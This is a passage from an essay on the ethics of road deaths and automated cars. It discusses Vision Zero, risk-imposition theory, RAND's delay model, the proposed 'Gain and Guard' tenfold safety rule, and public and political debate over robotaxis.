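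The risk is also unevenly spread. Shill cites research in which the danger to pedestrians was more than a third higher for people aged 50 and over than for the general population, and almost twice as high from age 75. Pedestrians in wheelchairs died at a rate 36% above that of pedestrians overall. Some of the difference with age is probably because older people are more likely to die from the same impact, but that doesn't make the trade-off any better for them. The toll also leaves out deaths from exhaust fumes. Shill cites an estimate of 58,300 early deaths a year from this cause, based on conditions in 2005, and many of those people may have driven very little.

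The individual-risk reply works well for an adult who drives and much less well for an old woman who lives beside a fast road and has no car. She might still prefer a country with cars to one without them, but she has good reason to ask for slower traffic where she crosses.

### What "acceptable" means

People who disagree about whether the toll is acceptable may mean different things by "acceptable". A toll is *tolerated* if people go on living with it, *worthwhile* if the activity that causes it does more good than harm, and *justifiable* if the people who die had no reasonable complaint about the terms on which they ran the risk. Americans plainly tolerate the present toll, and it is probably worthwhile if the only alternative is a country without motor traffic. It is much less clear whether the toll is justifiable to the woman beside the fast road.

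Arguments often slide from one sense of "acceptable" to another. Calabresi pointed out that societies accept deaths for the sake of convenience, in a passage quoted by the law professor Gregory Keating in *Pricelessness and Life* (2005). Planners built a tunnel under Mont Blanc, partly to shorten the journey from Rome to Paris, knowing that about one man would die for each kilometre. This is good evidence of what people tolerate, but it is evidence that the shorter journey was worth the deaths only if somebody compared the two and judged well. People who get into a car rarely make that comparison.

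Even if road travel is worthwhile overall, its death toll may not be justifiable, because the total benefit can exceed the total harm even when some of the people who die gained little from it.

People also confuse "worthwhile" with "good enough". Cars with 36,640 deaths a year may be better than no cars, but that doesn't make them better than cars with 20,000 deaths. Calabresi's deity makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, while governments can choose among many road systems, and several rich countries have much lower death rates. Automated driving could add another option. A death toll that was justified in 1985 may no longer be justified once people can make the same journeys with fewer deaths.

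Campaigners can make the opposite mistake by saying that no road death is acceptable. They usually mean that somebody has a duty to reduce the toll, but the statement seems to imply that cars aren't worth having, which few of them believe.

### Why road deaths seem normal

Some researchers think people judge driving more leniently than other dangerous activities. They call this *motonormativity*, the largely unconscious assumption that travel is, and must remain, mainly by car. In *Motonormativity*, the study that introduced the term, Walker, Tapp and Davis had a polling company ask 2,157 British adults to rate five statements in October 2016. About half rated statements about driving. The others rated the same statements with a few words changed, such as "driving" to "working" or "car fumes" to "cigarette fumes".

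Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the experiment with 403 Americans. The table shows the share who agreed with two of the statements. The British figures on injury come from Streetsblog USA's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think* (2023).

| Statement | Country | Driving version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is natural in driving (or working), and people have to accept possible serious injury | Britain | 61% | 31% |
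| | United States | 75% | 34% |
| People shouldn't drive (or smoke) where others have to breathe the fumes | Britain | 17% | 75% |
| | United States | 20% | 94% |

British people who didn't drive mostly gave the same answers as those who did, though 31% of non-drivers objected to car fumes, compared with 18% of drivers. Adrian Davis, one of the researchers, suggests in Swansea University's *the blind spot that stops us seeing the dangers of motoring* (2023) that people who have only known a world that puts motorists first come to think of it as proper. The results fit that explanation, but the survey didn't test it.

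Walker and colleagues consider it nonsensical to judge toxic fumes differently according to their source. That seems too strong, because driving gets people to work and smoking doesn't, so someone can consistently object to cigarette smoke and tolerate car fumes. Driving is also more dangerous than most jobs. About 5,000 Americans a year die from injuries at work, many of them in road crashes. And people who agree that drivers "have to accept" possible injury might mean only that the danger exists, or they might mean that injured drivers have no complaint. The researchers also say they chose questions likely to reveal a difference. British answers hardly differed on one pair, about a delivery driver or a chef who bends safety rules.

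A later, more careful study found more mixed results. In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) asked 2,035 people in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands to rate both versions of each statement. Respondents again objected far more to cigarette smoke than to exhaust. But in all three countries they were less likely to agree that nothing can stop people dying in traffic than that nothing can stop people dying of disease. They were also less willing to spend non-drivers' taxes on drivers than non-cyclists' taxes on cyclists, which is the reverse of a bias towards cars.

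The overall bias was lower in the Netherlands than in the other two countries, which suggests that it depends partly on where people live. However, answers to the five pairs of statements were only weakly related to one another, so they may not measure a single attitude, and the samples weren't representative. The surveys are good evidence that people expect less safety on the road than at work, but not that people think the deaths are inevitable or worth it. The public's tolerance of the toll is therefore poor evidence that the toll is worthwhile.

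### Vision Zero

In October 1997, Sweden's parliament voted by a large majority to adopt Vision Zero, a policy based on the principle that it can never be ethically acceptable for people to die or be seriously injured on the roads. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999), co-written by Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, explains what follows from this principle.

The policy sets no deadline for reaching zero. The goal describes a safe road system for planners to work towards. It covers deaths, as well as injuries from which people don't recover within a certain time, but mostly leaves out minor crashes. An intersection can therefore become safer even if it has more crashes. This often happens when a roundabout replaces traffic lights, because cars hit each other more gently.

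Tingvall and Haworth reject road planners' usual practice of weighing lives against mobility, quoting the rule that "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". They ask instead how much mobility a safe system allows. They assume that people will always make mistakes and that the human body can withstand only so much force. Engineers therefore have to keep the force in any foreseeable crash below the level that causes lasting injury, mostly by controlling speed.

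They suggest a long-term maximum of 30 km/h (19 mph) wherever a car could hit a pedestrian, 50 km/h where cars could hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they could collide head-on. Only roads that rule out side-on and head-on collisions could allow 100 km/h or more. These limits assume that cars are well designed and that everyone in them wears a seat belt. A town that wants faster traffic has to separate pedestrians from cars or build a barrier between the lanes.

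This gives supporters of Vision Zero an answer to Alastair Norcross's slippery-slope argument from a 50 mph limit to a ban on private cars. Limits need to fall only until a crash no longer kills or maims, and that speed depends on the road. Someone could still die in a crash at 19 mph, so the answer is incomplete, but the policy doesn't lead to a ban.

Supporters of Vision Zero say they are only asking for the standard that already applies elsewhere. *This is Vision Zero*, a statement by Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, argues that people already take it for granted that nobody should die in accidents at work or on railways, ships and planes. People still die at work, but few would say that what the workers produce justifies those deaths. Many people do think the benefits of driving justify road deaths.

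Vision Zero also changes who is responsible. Under ordinary traffic law, drivers have a general duty to avoid accidents, so whenever two cars collide, at least one driver has broken the law. Tingvall and Haworth give the ultimate responsibility to the system's designers, who include road authorities and car makers. Road users must follow the rules, but if they can't, won't or don't know how, the designers must find another way to prevent the injuries. A drunk driver is still to blame, but the designers also have to ask why he was able to start the car. Tingvall and Haworth recommend devices that stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, and others that limit its speed. A later paper, also titled *Vision zero*, adds that authorities have used traffic rules as an excuse for not changing the system.

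Automated driving would come close to this division of responsibility, because the company designs the system that drives and the passenger does nothing. But Tingvall and Haworth doubted that even advanced technology would eliminate every crash, so they would want to limit the force of those that remained.

### Objections to Vision Zero

Many critics call zero road deaths unreachable. When Swedish researchers interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety in the mid-2000s, most considered the goal important but unrealistic. Some management theorists argue that unreachable goals are irrational because people stop trying once they realise they will fail. Defenders reply that nobody expects to achieve perfect equality or justice either, and that a goal can be useful if people can get closer to it. Vision Zero also avoids much of the problem because engineers can use its speed rules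 to decide what to change on a particular road, however far away zero is.

The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik raised a more serious objection in 1999. Money spent on preventing the last few road deaths can't be spent on hospitals, so total deaths could rise. This should worry even someone who gives lives absolute priority over time. Other critics say that the pursuit of safety leaves too little room for the rest of life. The transport researcher Richard Allsop argued that people use the roads to live fully, and that living involves much more than keeping safe.

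Defenders answer that Vision Zero allows compromises but treats them as temporary. They compare it with the law on killing. Police budgets are limited, and more officers would prevent some killings, but no government sets an economically ideal number of killings.

That is a sensible policy, but it isn't quite what the slogan promises. A government that puts off a safety barrier to build a school has exchanged some safety for another benefit. In practice, if the barrier costs more than the lives it would save are worth, officials using cost-benefit analysis have no further duty until prices change. Under Vision Zero, the road is still unsafe and somebody has a duty to look for a cheaper barrier.

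A final objection is that people choose to take risks. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, asks whether Vision Zero is more ethical than other approaches. She doubts that aiming for zero differs much from reducing deaths as far as possible, since either way people can only do their best. She also points out that society accepts deaths from skiing, fishing and swimming because people choose those activities. Defenders of Vision Zero reply that a skier would happily take the same slope with less danger. Most people who die on the road were only trying to get somewhere, and many were driving carefully when somebody else hit them. The comparison with skiing fits a lone driver speeding on an empty road much better than it fits a child killed in traffic.

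### Does avoiding harm come before providing benefits?

Keating defends a position between Vision Zero's absolute rule and the official method. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, he argues that preventing serious injury has priority over providing most benefits. Death or a crippling injury destroys abilities that people need for almost any life they might choose, so it harms them whatever their goals. The value of a benefit usually depends on what someone wants. Exceptional hand-eye coordination, for instance, helps a tennis player but is of little use to a law professor. A state that leaves people to choose their own goals therefore has a special reason to protect the abilities they need to pursue them.

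Keating also distinguishes one person's choice from a choice that affects many. A car buyer can reasonably decide that an optional safety feature isn't worth the money if she bears both the cost and the risk. But when one person dies and others gain time, nobody experiences both the loss and the gain. In Keating's example, a shipowner who ties up at a dock in a storm to save the ship can pay for the damage to the dock afterwards. Nobody can compensate a dead pedestrian, so the terms have to be fair before anyone takes the risk.

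Keating thinks of harm as a bad condition, such as blindness or a lost leg, rather than a change from what people expected. By that standard, a road death is no less a harm because a country is used to 36,640 of them a year. If the present toll is instead the baseline for judging harm, the lives that automated cars save look like a bonus, and a company that delays the cars has only withheld a benefit.

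In practice, he favours two standards that American law already uses for some dangers, such as pollution and pesticides. A "safe" standard requires regulators to remove every significant risk of serious harm, while a "feasible" standard requires them to reduce risks as far as they can without destroying the activity. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety device would add $300 to the price of each of the 16 million new vehicles Americans buy in a year and would prevent 240 deaths. It would cost $4.8 billion, or $20 million per life saved, and so fail the official test, which values a life at $14.2 million. But it would pass the feasibility test, because people would still buy cars.

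Keating doesn't rule out trading lives for other goods. His priority covers only significant risks, and a good of comparable value can justify even those. Road travel as a whole probably counts as a significant risk. In a 1980 case about benzene, US Supreme Court justices suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could be significant, and the lifetime risk on American roads is about eight times that. But a slightly higher cruising speed may add a risk far too small to be significant.

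Which goods count as comparable matters a great deal for automated driving. Reaching a hospital or holding a job is essential to living a life of one's own, while reading on the way to work is not. In his 2005 essay, Keating calls it unfair to put lives in significant danger "for the sake of trivial gains to others". The official method can't make this distinction because it converts every benefit into dollars. On Keating's view, as on the relevance view, a blind passenger's independence could justify some risk that a more pleasant commute could not.

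The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner say that nobody has found a theory of well-being that supports the feasibility standard. Keating answers that its basis is fairness to the people at risk, not well-being. In the 2005 essay, he recognises a harder problem. Regulators stop requiring precautions when more would threaten the activity's survival, which depends on people's willingness to pay for it. The standard therefore depends on the market values he wanted to keep out, and a barely profitable industry may have to do less to protect people than a rich one.

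The rule could also save fewer lives than another use of the money. If some other measure could save lives at $5 million each, the $4.8 billion for the device would prevent 960 deaths instead of 240. Someone who cares most about preventing serious harm should want the other measure. Keating notes that people spend freely to rescue trapped miners, even though the money might save more lives elsewhere, and defends this as a way of expressing solidarity. That defense is much less convincing for a device on a new car, because nobody knows whom either use of the money would save.

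## Is it enough for automated cars to be safer than human drivers?

If automated driving eventually saves 26,400 American lives a year, then each year of delay costs about 26,400 lives. Very few of those deaths come in the first year. Waymo's present fleet saves roughly two lives a year, so starting twelve months late makes almost no difference at first. But adoption then runs a year behind in every later year too. Let *s*₁ be the lives saved in the first year, *s*₂ in the second, and so on until the savings level off in year *n*. With a year's delay, the country gets nothing in the first year, *s*₁ in the second and *s*₂ in the third, so the total loss is

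*s*₁ + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*s*₃ − *s*₂) + … + (*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁) = *s*ₙ.

A one-year delay loses one full year of the final benefit, or about 72 lives for each day of delay. Drivers also lose a year of easier travel. If automated cars did 90% of the driving and made each hour 30% less burdensome, that year would be worth about 26 billion hours to them.

The calculation holds only if a delay pushes back the whole path of adoption. A city that keeps robotaxis out for a year doesn't stop Waymo from expanding elsewhere, and the city may catch up later. The final benefit will also be smaller if human driving gets safer. If the annual toll were 25,000 deaths, the same assumptions would give 18,000 lives saved a year. Most of the loss would also come decades from now, and at the U.S. Department of Transportation's 7% discount rate, a death 30 years from now counts for about an eighth as much as a death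 today.

### RAND's case against waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the effects of waiting for much safer automated cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares a policy that lets the public use automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains the model behind the comparison. Users enter assumptions about how much people will drive, how fast human driving gets safer, how quickly people switch to automated cars and how much extra travel the cars bring. They also enter assumptions about how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and whether older cars can receive the improvements. The model calculates the deaths each year with and without the cars. It makes no forecast of its own, so the researchers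 ran 500 scenarios.

Over the long term, the 10% policy saved more lives than either stricter policy in every scenario, and over half a million more in many of them. Over the short term, it saved more lives in nearly every scenario, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios. In one, people can buy cars that are 10% safer in 2020, the cars become 90% safer by 2035, and by 2060 they do 80% of the driving. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and take only 30 years to reach the same share. Those save 580,000. The 20-year wait costs 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year, which is very close to the simple sum above.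 (The match is partly luck, since RAND assumed that the toll would grow without automated cars.)

The result depends heavily on how the cars improve. RAND assumed that they learn mainly by driving many miles on public roads, so a strict rule that keeps them off the road also keeps them from improving. RAND acknowledges that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but calls this implausible.

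Waymo has since done something close to that. It drove about 39 million driverless miles in its three main cities in 2024, according to figures IIHS collected, or one mile for every 84,000 that Americans drove. Yet by the end of that year, its cars were crashing 68% less often than human drivers by IIHS's count. Waymo far exceeded RAND's 10% with a small fleet, in a few cities, after long testing. So a demanding standard probably loses fewer lives to delay than RAND's model suggested, at least on city streets.

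RAND's timetable was also too optimistic. It imagined a launch in 2020, but six years later nobody can buy a car that does all the driving. The technology was hard to develop and is still expensive, and no rule demanding perfection caused the delay.

RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had worked on Google's self-driving car project. RAND says that neither the spouse nor the companies influenced the report, and that it paid for the work with gifts from its supporters and its own income.

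### Why 10% is hard to check

A rule that admits automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers requires evidence that they are. If deaths were the only measure, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance, which would take Waymo's fleet more than a century. Injury crashes are far more common, so about 72 million miles would be enough.

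But that assumes we know the human rate exactly, and we don't. The two published benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of more than three, so a company could pass or fail a 10% test depending on which one it chose. A higher bar leaves room for this kind of error, and that seems to me a better reason to set one than any special suspicion of machines.

### Ten times safer, and nowhere worse

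Families for Safe Streets, a national group that relatives of crash victims founded in 2014, wants a much higher bar. Its framework, *Safety First, Always*, published in June 2026, centres on the "Gain and Guard" rule. Before deploying its cars at full commercial scale, a company would have to show that their rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are no more than a tenth of human drivers' rates, averaged over all the conditions in which the cars are approved to drive. It would also have to show that those rates are no higher than human drivers' in any one of those conditions.

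Engineers call such a set of conditions an *operational design domain*. It might be mapped city streets in dry weather, or freeways by day. If the fleet drives *m* miles in a domain, with a crash rate of *a* where human drivers would have a rate of *h*, then the two halves of the rule are

- Gain: the sum of *m* × *a* over all domains is at most a tenth of the sum of *m* × *h*
- Guard: *a* is no higher than *h* in every domain

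Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 95% of its miles on city streets, where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the automated cars have 0.2. The other 5% are on freeways, where human drivers have 1 and the cars have 1.2. Overall the cars are about 15 times safer, so they easily pass the first test, but they fail the second because they are worse than human drivers on freeways.

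Other standards are less strict. Germany's ethics code calls for a positive balance of risks, meaning less harm overall than human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a "competent and careful" driver, according to *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review in the newsletter Changing Lanes by Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework.

Miller argues that requiring automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers is reasonable because Waymo already meets that standard. It does for crashes with serious injuries, where the 94% reduction he cites makes its cars about 17 times safer, but not for the other rates in the rule. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars between five and six times safer, and on the IIHS count of all reportable crashes they are about three times safer.

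Better driving alone might not close that gap. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo mainly caused, or might have mainly caused, ten of the crashes. Without those ten, the reduction would have been 73% instead of 68%, still well short of 90%. As long as people keep running into the backs of automated cars, the rule as written could bar a car that almost never makes a mistake. Applying the tenfold test only to serious crashes, or to crashes that the car helped to cause, would fix this.

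The framework addresses RAND's argument by letting cars that are less than ten times safer than human drivers carry passengers in supervised stages. It gives two and four times safer as example thresholds for pilots, and regulators decide when a company moves to the next stage. Learner's permits work in much the same way. States let teenagers drive, though they crash more than adults, because they need practice to learn.

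The number of lives lost by waiting therefore depends on how long the supervised stages hold back growth. A year's wait that permanently raised the cut in deaths from 80% to 90% would save about 3,300 more lives a year once the cars did 90% of the driving, so it would take eight years to make up for the 26,400 lost. But companies can send most improvements to cars already on the road, so waiting saves lives overall only if the rule leads to improvements that companies wouldn't have made anyway. It might, because a company with no serious rivals could easily decide that an 80% reduction was good enough.

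### The comparison with aviation

Conner (2026), the group's policy counsel, argues in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that human driving is the wrong standard for automated cars. Commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile, and airlines in the United States kill almost no passengers in a typical year. He credits this to how governments regulate aviation. Independent officials certify a plane before it carries anyone, engineers build in backup systems, and investigators who don't work for the airline examine each crash so every airline can learn from it. Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own cars and recall them later if they find defects. In the long run, Conner wants automated cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

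The figure of 1,000 overstates what regulation can do. Most of the risk of a flight comes from takeoff and landing, so the risk per mile is lower on long flights. Planes also have professional pilots, fly in controlled airspace, and don't have to avoid pedestrians in flight.

People who can't take an automated car will usually go in a human-driven one, so a rule that bans an automated car five times safer leaves them with the more dangerous option. Airlines also carried passengers for decades before reaching their present safety record, while investigators learned from crashes that would now seem shocking.

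The aviation industry's way of learning carries over best to automated cars. Requiring every robotaxi company to report its mileage would let outsiders compare the fleets, at very little cost and without delaying anyone.

### Where the cars might be worse

The second half of the rule gives up less than it seems to, because someone who cared only about total deaths would follow it too. If automated cars are more dangerous than people in snow, the fewest people will die when automated cars drive in good weather and people drive in the snow. The exception is a traveller who can't drive. She may have no other way to get to work on a snowy day, and would perhaps accept a somewhat higher risk to get there.

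California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, and that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California.

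The department had little choice but to act on the cars' behavior without waiting for a crash rate. Miller points out that the smaller the domain, the harder it is to tell a dangerous fleet from an unlucky one. A regulator who relied on deaths alone would need 272 million miles without a death to clear each domain, or 2.7 billion miles to clear ten. Miller suggests judging each domain by injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations instead, with a minimum sample agreed beforehand. The framework already proposes suspending companies whose cars repeatedly break traffic laws, even without a crash.

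A company can keep its cars out of the snow, but it can't keep them away from wheelchair users on the streets where it operates. If its cars halved deaths overall but were 20% more likely than human drivers to kill someone in a wheelchair, wheelchair users would have a good complaint, because they would bear extra risk so that other people could be safer. Families for Safe Streets wants companies to show, before certification, that their cars detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

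*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses a subtler case, from a 2014 patent that describes an automated car travelling between a large truck and a small car. The automated car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm than hitting the truck. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would therefore have slightly more crashes than truck drivers.

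If the small-car drivers are still safer than they were among human drivers, they have gained less than the truck drivers, but nobody has made them worse off, and this would pass the Guard test. If their risk has gone up, the company is protecting some people at the expense of others, and the small-car drivers have the same complaint as the wheelchair users. In both cases they could fairly ask the company to say what its cars do and why.

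### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Suppose automated cars killed 500 people where human drivers would have killed 1,000. Most of the 500 would probably be different people from the 1,000. A relative of someone the cars killed could say that the victim would otherwise be alive, and that saving strangers doesn't change that.

Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Let *k* be how many times worse it is, and *c* the cut in deaths. If nobody who dies under the new system would have died under the old one, then replacing human drivers is justified when

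*k* < 1 / (1 − *c*).

If automated cars cut deaths by 10%, they are acceptable only if *k* is below about 1.1, so even a slight extra weight on causing deaths rules them out. The limit rises to 5 with an 80% cut and to 10 with a 90% cut. We would expect someone who thinks causing a death is nearly ten times as bad as letting one happen to demand cars that are ten times safer.

Some extra weight seems right for the company, since its software does the driving. But the formula counts against the company every death its cars are involved in, including many it didn't cause. In each of the three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars described earlier, another driver or rider started the chain of events.

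The company also has a duty to fix the dangerous faults it knows about, however many lives its cars save elsewhere. If Waymo knows that its cars drive into construction zones, it has to fix that fault, just as a surgeon with the best record in the hospital still can't operate drunk.

The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them is much weaker for a regulator. A state licenses human drivers, builds their roads and sets their speed limits, so it is already involved in the deaths those drivers cause. When it forbids a safer car, it stops someone else from saving people, which is more than failing to save them itself. A regulator who knew that a car was safer for everyone on the road would have little reason to count the deaths the car causes more heavily than the deaths it prevents.

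Officials have other reasons for caution. By approving a car, they tell pedestrians who can't check for themselves that it is safe. They also know that newspapers will link a death in an approved car to their decision, but not the deaths caused by delay. That second reason explains a lot of official caution but doesn't justify it.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Most people want self-driving cars to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers. In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 873 Americans how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer.

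The researchers blame two biases. One is that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded safer cars. The other is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it does as well as a person. People asked about a human driver were more willing to ride than people asked about an equally safe automated car, at least at the higher levels of safety.

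In the third study, the researchers told half the participants that most people wrongly think they drive better than average. These participants then ranked themselves about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, and they accepted less safe human drivers. Their safety demands on self-driving cars hardly changed, so correcting people's opinion of their own driving doesn't seem to be enough to lower those demands.

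Some of the demand makes sense, though. A few very dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate, so most people can be safer than average. (The second study avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves against other drivers, and the typical person still claimed to be better than 76% of them.) If a tenth of drivers caused half of all deaths, the other nine-tenths would be 44% safer than average, and a car only 10% safer than average would be about 60% more dangerous than their own driving. If all of them switched to that car and the dangerous tenth kept driving, deaths would rise by 31%. With a car 80% safer than average, the same switch would cut deaths by about a third.

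RAND compares automated cars with the average driver, but the safety benefit depends on which drivers switch to them. A car that is safer than the average driver may still be less safe than a careful one, so being safer than average is not enough for careful drivers.

The researchers acknowledge that answers about imaginary cars are also a poor guide to what people do once real ones arrive. Waymo's weekly trips rose from 50,000 to 500,000 in two years, according to a July 2026 column in Reason. But the 2026 survey of Los Angeles County found that the public as a whole remains doubtful.

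The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks this doubt is causing deaths. His *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic signals dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops, and some asked remote staff for confirmation. The staff couldn't keep up, so cars were left waiting at junctions. The scene made the news, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on the road on an average day, and that those deaths went unreported.

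He is right that the coverage was lopsided, but the stalled cars were a real problem. Human drivers don't all stop at once for the same reason, and a car stuck at a junction can hold up an ambulance, a harm that crash statistics would not include.

### What a disaster would cost

For someone who only counts lives, the best argument for a higher bar is the risk of an early disaster. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

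Releasing the cars a year early saves 26,400 lives if all goes well. If a disaster would set automated driving back by five years, early release is still worth it unless it raises the chance of that disaster by more than 20 percentage points. For a ten-year setback, the limit is 10 points.

In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. Uber and Cruise each stopped after a bad crash, but Waymo kept growing through both. A software update that killed dozens of people in a day might stop more than one company.

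Shariff and colleagues suspect that promises of safety make the backlash worse. They cite experiments in which people reacted especially badly to harm from things meant to protect them. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, although the second was safer overall. Companies that sell automated cars as lifesavers may therefore face a stronger backlash after each death. The researchers suggest that advocates have put too much emphasis on safety. This is advice about persuasion, and saving lives could still be the best reason to want the cars even if it is a poor way to promote them.

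### Lives in the permit fights of 2026

Supporters of robotaxis now argue in state politics that delaying the cars causes deaths. In a Reason column, John Stossel writes that politicians who slow the cars down "have blood on their hands". He criticizes Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator whose bill would require a human driver at the wheel of every vehicle for hire. Veronique de Rugy, also in Reason, cites the 36,640 road deaths in 2025 and blames unions and trial lawyers for the resistance. In a New York Times op-ed quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin makes a similar argument by comparison with medicine, where doctors stop a trial early if a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo.

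The comparison with a trial is weaker than it sounds. When doctors end a trial, their evidence covers only the treatment they tested and the kind of patient they tested it on. Similarly, Waymo's record justifies more Waymo cars on city streets, but not another company's cars or Waymo's on freeways. Pedestrians, unlike trial patients, also never agreed to take part.

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety offices, takes a more modest view. After IIHS published its count, GHSA wrote in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard".

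Opponents mostly argue that automated cars threaten jobs. Sepulveda wants to protect taxi and Uber drivers, and the unions that stalled legislation in Illinois and Massachusetts made the same case (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*; Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). On safety, Sepulveda points out that a Waymo struck a child in California and that its record is "not 100 percent safety". No automated car or human driver would ever meet a standard of perfect safety.

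Critics with a better safety argument ask who is verifying that automated cars are safer. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes a warning from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that policymakers shouldn't assume automated cars will reduce deaths. In an article that opponents filed with Oregon's legislature, the transport writer David Zipper mocks the promise of "road safety nirvana" and disputes the idea that regulations that delay the cars are killing people (Zipper, 2026). Conner argues that settling for cars only as safe as human drivers would itself cause thousands of avoidable deaths.

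Stossel's charge is too strong when applied to any single state. At the rate Waymo's fleet saves lives now, New York's refusal to admit a few hundred cars would lead, on average, to less than one additional death in the first year. The loss of life would become large only if enough states refused the cars that investment and adoption slowed across the country. A state that admits the cars in stages and publishes what it learns about them gives up very little of the eventual benefit.

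## Should an automated car drive more slowly than its passengers want?

A company can usually make its cars safer by having them drive more slowly, but most passengers want to arrive sooner. In 2020 IIHS argued that automated cars would prevent most crashes only if their designers chose safety over speed whenever the two conflicted.

The argument is based on 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007 in which somebody called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed a tow. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) divides the drivers' mistakes into five classes.

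| Class of mistake | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Drink, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | The wrong evasive action, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another car's speed | 17% |

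The first row covers only crashes that involved no other kind of mistake. The last three rows overlap, because a driver can make several mistakes at once.

The researchers imagined a country in which every vehicle was automated. The cars detected every hazard and had no drunk or sleeping drivers, but otherwise they made the same driving choices as people. Such cars would prevent the crashes in the first two rows, about a third of the total. Many of the rest involved something a driver had chosen to do. Speeding played a part in 23% of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

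Noticing a hazard is also only the first step in avoiding it. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software struggled at first to identify her at the side of the road. After identifying her, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car and didn't take the right evasive action.

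A third is probably too low even on these assumptions, because the sample includes only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*). It misses the hours when drivers are most likely to be drunk or asleep.

### The industry's objection

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE, 2020), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities, replied that designers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. It said that 38% of crashes involve those behaviours, added this to the 34% in the first version of the IIHS study, and concluded that automated cars would prevent 72% of crashes. PAVE also wrote on its blog that "no AV developer has even hinted" at letting riders trade safety for speed (quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous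 Vehicles*, 2020).

The 72% figure is too high. It seems to count crashes that involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre twice, and it assumes that a speeding driver who also misjudged a gap would have been fine at the legal speed. But PAVE was right that IIHS had assumed, rather than found, that the cars would make decisions like people. Jessica Cicchino, who co-wrote the study, described its purpose similarly in comments carried by Carrier Management, saying the goal was to show that if designers ignore these other errors, "self-driving cars won't deliver massive safety benefits".

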